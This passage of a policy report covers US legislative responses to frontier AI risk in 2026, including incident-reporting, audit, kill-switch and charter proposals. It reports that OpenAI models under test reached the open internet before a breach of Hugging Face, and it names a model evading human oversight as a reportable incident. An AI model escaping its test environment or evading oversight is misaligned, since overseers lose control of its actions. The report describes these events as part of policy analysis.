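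In September 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal hosted a hearing on surveillance AI at which a former Meta employee spoke. On 1 October she released a plan to make AI companies obtain a federal charter, with executives certifying safety every quarter under penalty of perjury. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes the plan as a framework, not an introduced bill. It continues a campaign in which she sponsored a 2021 bill to stop dominant platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. The hearing may have added details to the plan, but she could hardly have designed a whole licensing system in the few weeks after it.

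The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with bringing Cruz, Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, together on one bill, which a decade of hearings had failed to do. His posts drew more than 100 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed him within hours. But Thune and Klobuchar had introduced the original version of the bill in 2023, as WLRN notes. Draft revisions were circulating within days of Coxon's resignation, and senators seldom settle a complicated bill that quickly, so work on them had probably begun before he resigned.

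Reuters made a more modest connection in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a report carried by Ya Libnan. It described growing alarm after Coxon resigned, while senators debated whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that companies were taking reasonable precautions. Coxon probably made the talks more urgent, but they still stalled.

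### Incident reporting, from testimony to a bill

Blumenthal complained in July 2023 that AI companies seemed to have no duty to report dangerous discoveries, and in 2024 Toner asked senators for incident disclosure. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would create such a duty.

Under the bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to need oversight. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, such as a model trying to evade human oversight or someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. For the most serious incidents, the department would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs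 within 48 hours.

In late May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. OpenAI would have had to report this by 7 June, 34 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, if the law had applied to those models, the company had treated the incident as an attempt to evade oversight, and the seven days had run from 31 May. Officials might have made OpenAI repair its test environment, or they might have received the report and done nothing with it. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for a report, but its exemption for structured testing might have excused OpenAI from filing one.

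The hearings may not have led to Moran's bill, even though it addresses Blumenthal's complaint almost exactly. Nearly three years passed between the first hearing and the bill, and states had acted in the meantime. California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026, according to Tam's *United States*. Moran's staff could have based the bill on that law rather than on the testimony.

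Insiders are more likely to have influenced the later changes to the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo had warned senators about automated AI research only weeks earlier. But Trahan's remedy is milder than the cut in computing power that Kokotajlo wanted, and others were also raising the subject. Abdul El-Sayed, for example, won a Senate seat in Michigan after campaigning to ban recursive self-improvement (Legum, 2026, *Will the new Congress stand up to Big Tech?*).

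### The breach, the companies and the election

The breach is the clearest cause of the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day, and a commentary, Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), told the two stories together. But the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement predates the breach. Obernolte and Trahan had released a draft in early June, more than a month before the attack, and ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reported that it required outside audits overseen by the Commerce Department. The breach may have won the bill more attention.

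The companies' calls for regulation influenced Schiff more visibly than any former employee did. The day after Amodei published his September essay on slowing AI development, Schiff wrote that he was glad the biggest companies wanted regulation. He called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted them at every company, "not simply those who agree to do so". At the end of November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that included outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

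Companies that ask for regulation can also draft their own bills. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A judge would have to order the suspension, and the law would override some state rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Former employees who have no company's interests to protect can tell legislators what such a draft leaves out.

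The midterm elections best explain the argument over state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Six days later Lieu said he would reject a bill that barred states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones, and on 19 November Trahan published a summary of a version that would leave stronger state laws in force. She may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The insiders' accounts of OpenAI had little to do with this change.

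Voters had given both parties a reason to act. In an NBC News exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The question combined the two subjects, so some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills rather than rogue AI agents.

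### The case for voluntary commitments

President Trump argues that the government already has adequate powers over technology companies. He has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax" and encouraged the industry to police itself. The accord he signed with six chief executives in September provided for internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

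Speed is the best argument for voluntary rules. Companies can appoint an auditor this month, while Congress has held hearings on frontier AI since 2023 without passing a law on it. Voluntary rules are also easier to revise, and a statute written for the agents of 2026 could be badly out of date by 2028. Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favours standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works with companies and keeps updating its guidance.

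Schiff argues that no company wants to slow down alone. He told a technology summit in October that there was "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem across the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Harris made the same point to senators in 2024 with his story about Facebook and TikTok.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and Schiff has warned against ceding ground to Chinese companies. That is a serious objection to the Sanders and Casar ban unless China accepts one too. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a direct channel to Beijing for AI emergencies, modelled on the Cold War "red phone", as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports.

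Some people object to legislating on insiders' fears at all. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be hard to defend if insiders' fears proved badly exaggerated. Audits and incident reports would still be worth having, because the breach of Hugging Face did happen.

John Kennedy supports a kill switch but wants the companies to control it, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Whatever the administration's reasons, the suspension gives Kennedy some grounds for caution, because it shows how much power a shutdown order gives a government over a company it is already quarrelling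 with. But a company that controls the switch may not use it, as when OpenAI did not stop its own tests in May though it could have.

### What incoming chairs have promised

Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. If he fails, he can reintroduce it as chair of the House Democratic caucus, the fourth-ranking post in the new majority.

Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and, if every member votes, 290 representatives. Hawley might vote for a liability bill, but overriding a veto of it would take at least ten more Republican senators.

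Hearings need far fewer votes than legislation. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is set to chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, said one of its first hearings would examine the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure, MeriTalk reports. She has also advertised for an adviser on AI security and safety, according to National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. Her committee oversees the subcommittee that Hawley chaired, so it would be a natural place to seek the internal messages he requested from OpenAI.

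Other plans are less specific. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, has promised to focus on "responsible regulations for AI". Robert Garcia, the incoming chair of House Oversight, responded to the election result with "Lawyer up", but he has put corruption in the Trump administration first. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, has promised a wide-ranging investigation of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. That investigation could take up time and staff that a committee might otherwise spend on model safety.

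National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress* warns that if the administration resists requests for documents and witnesses, committees may turn to companies and private citizens, who risk more by refusing. Former AI company employees are among those private citizens. Some incoming chairs have been lobbying against a single select committee on AI because they want to keep their own share of the subject, so several committees could question the same former employee.
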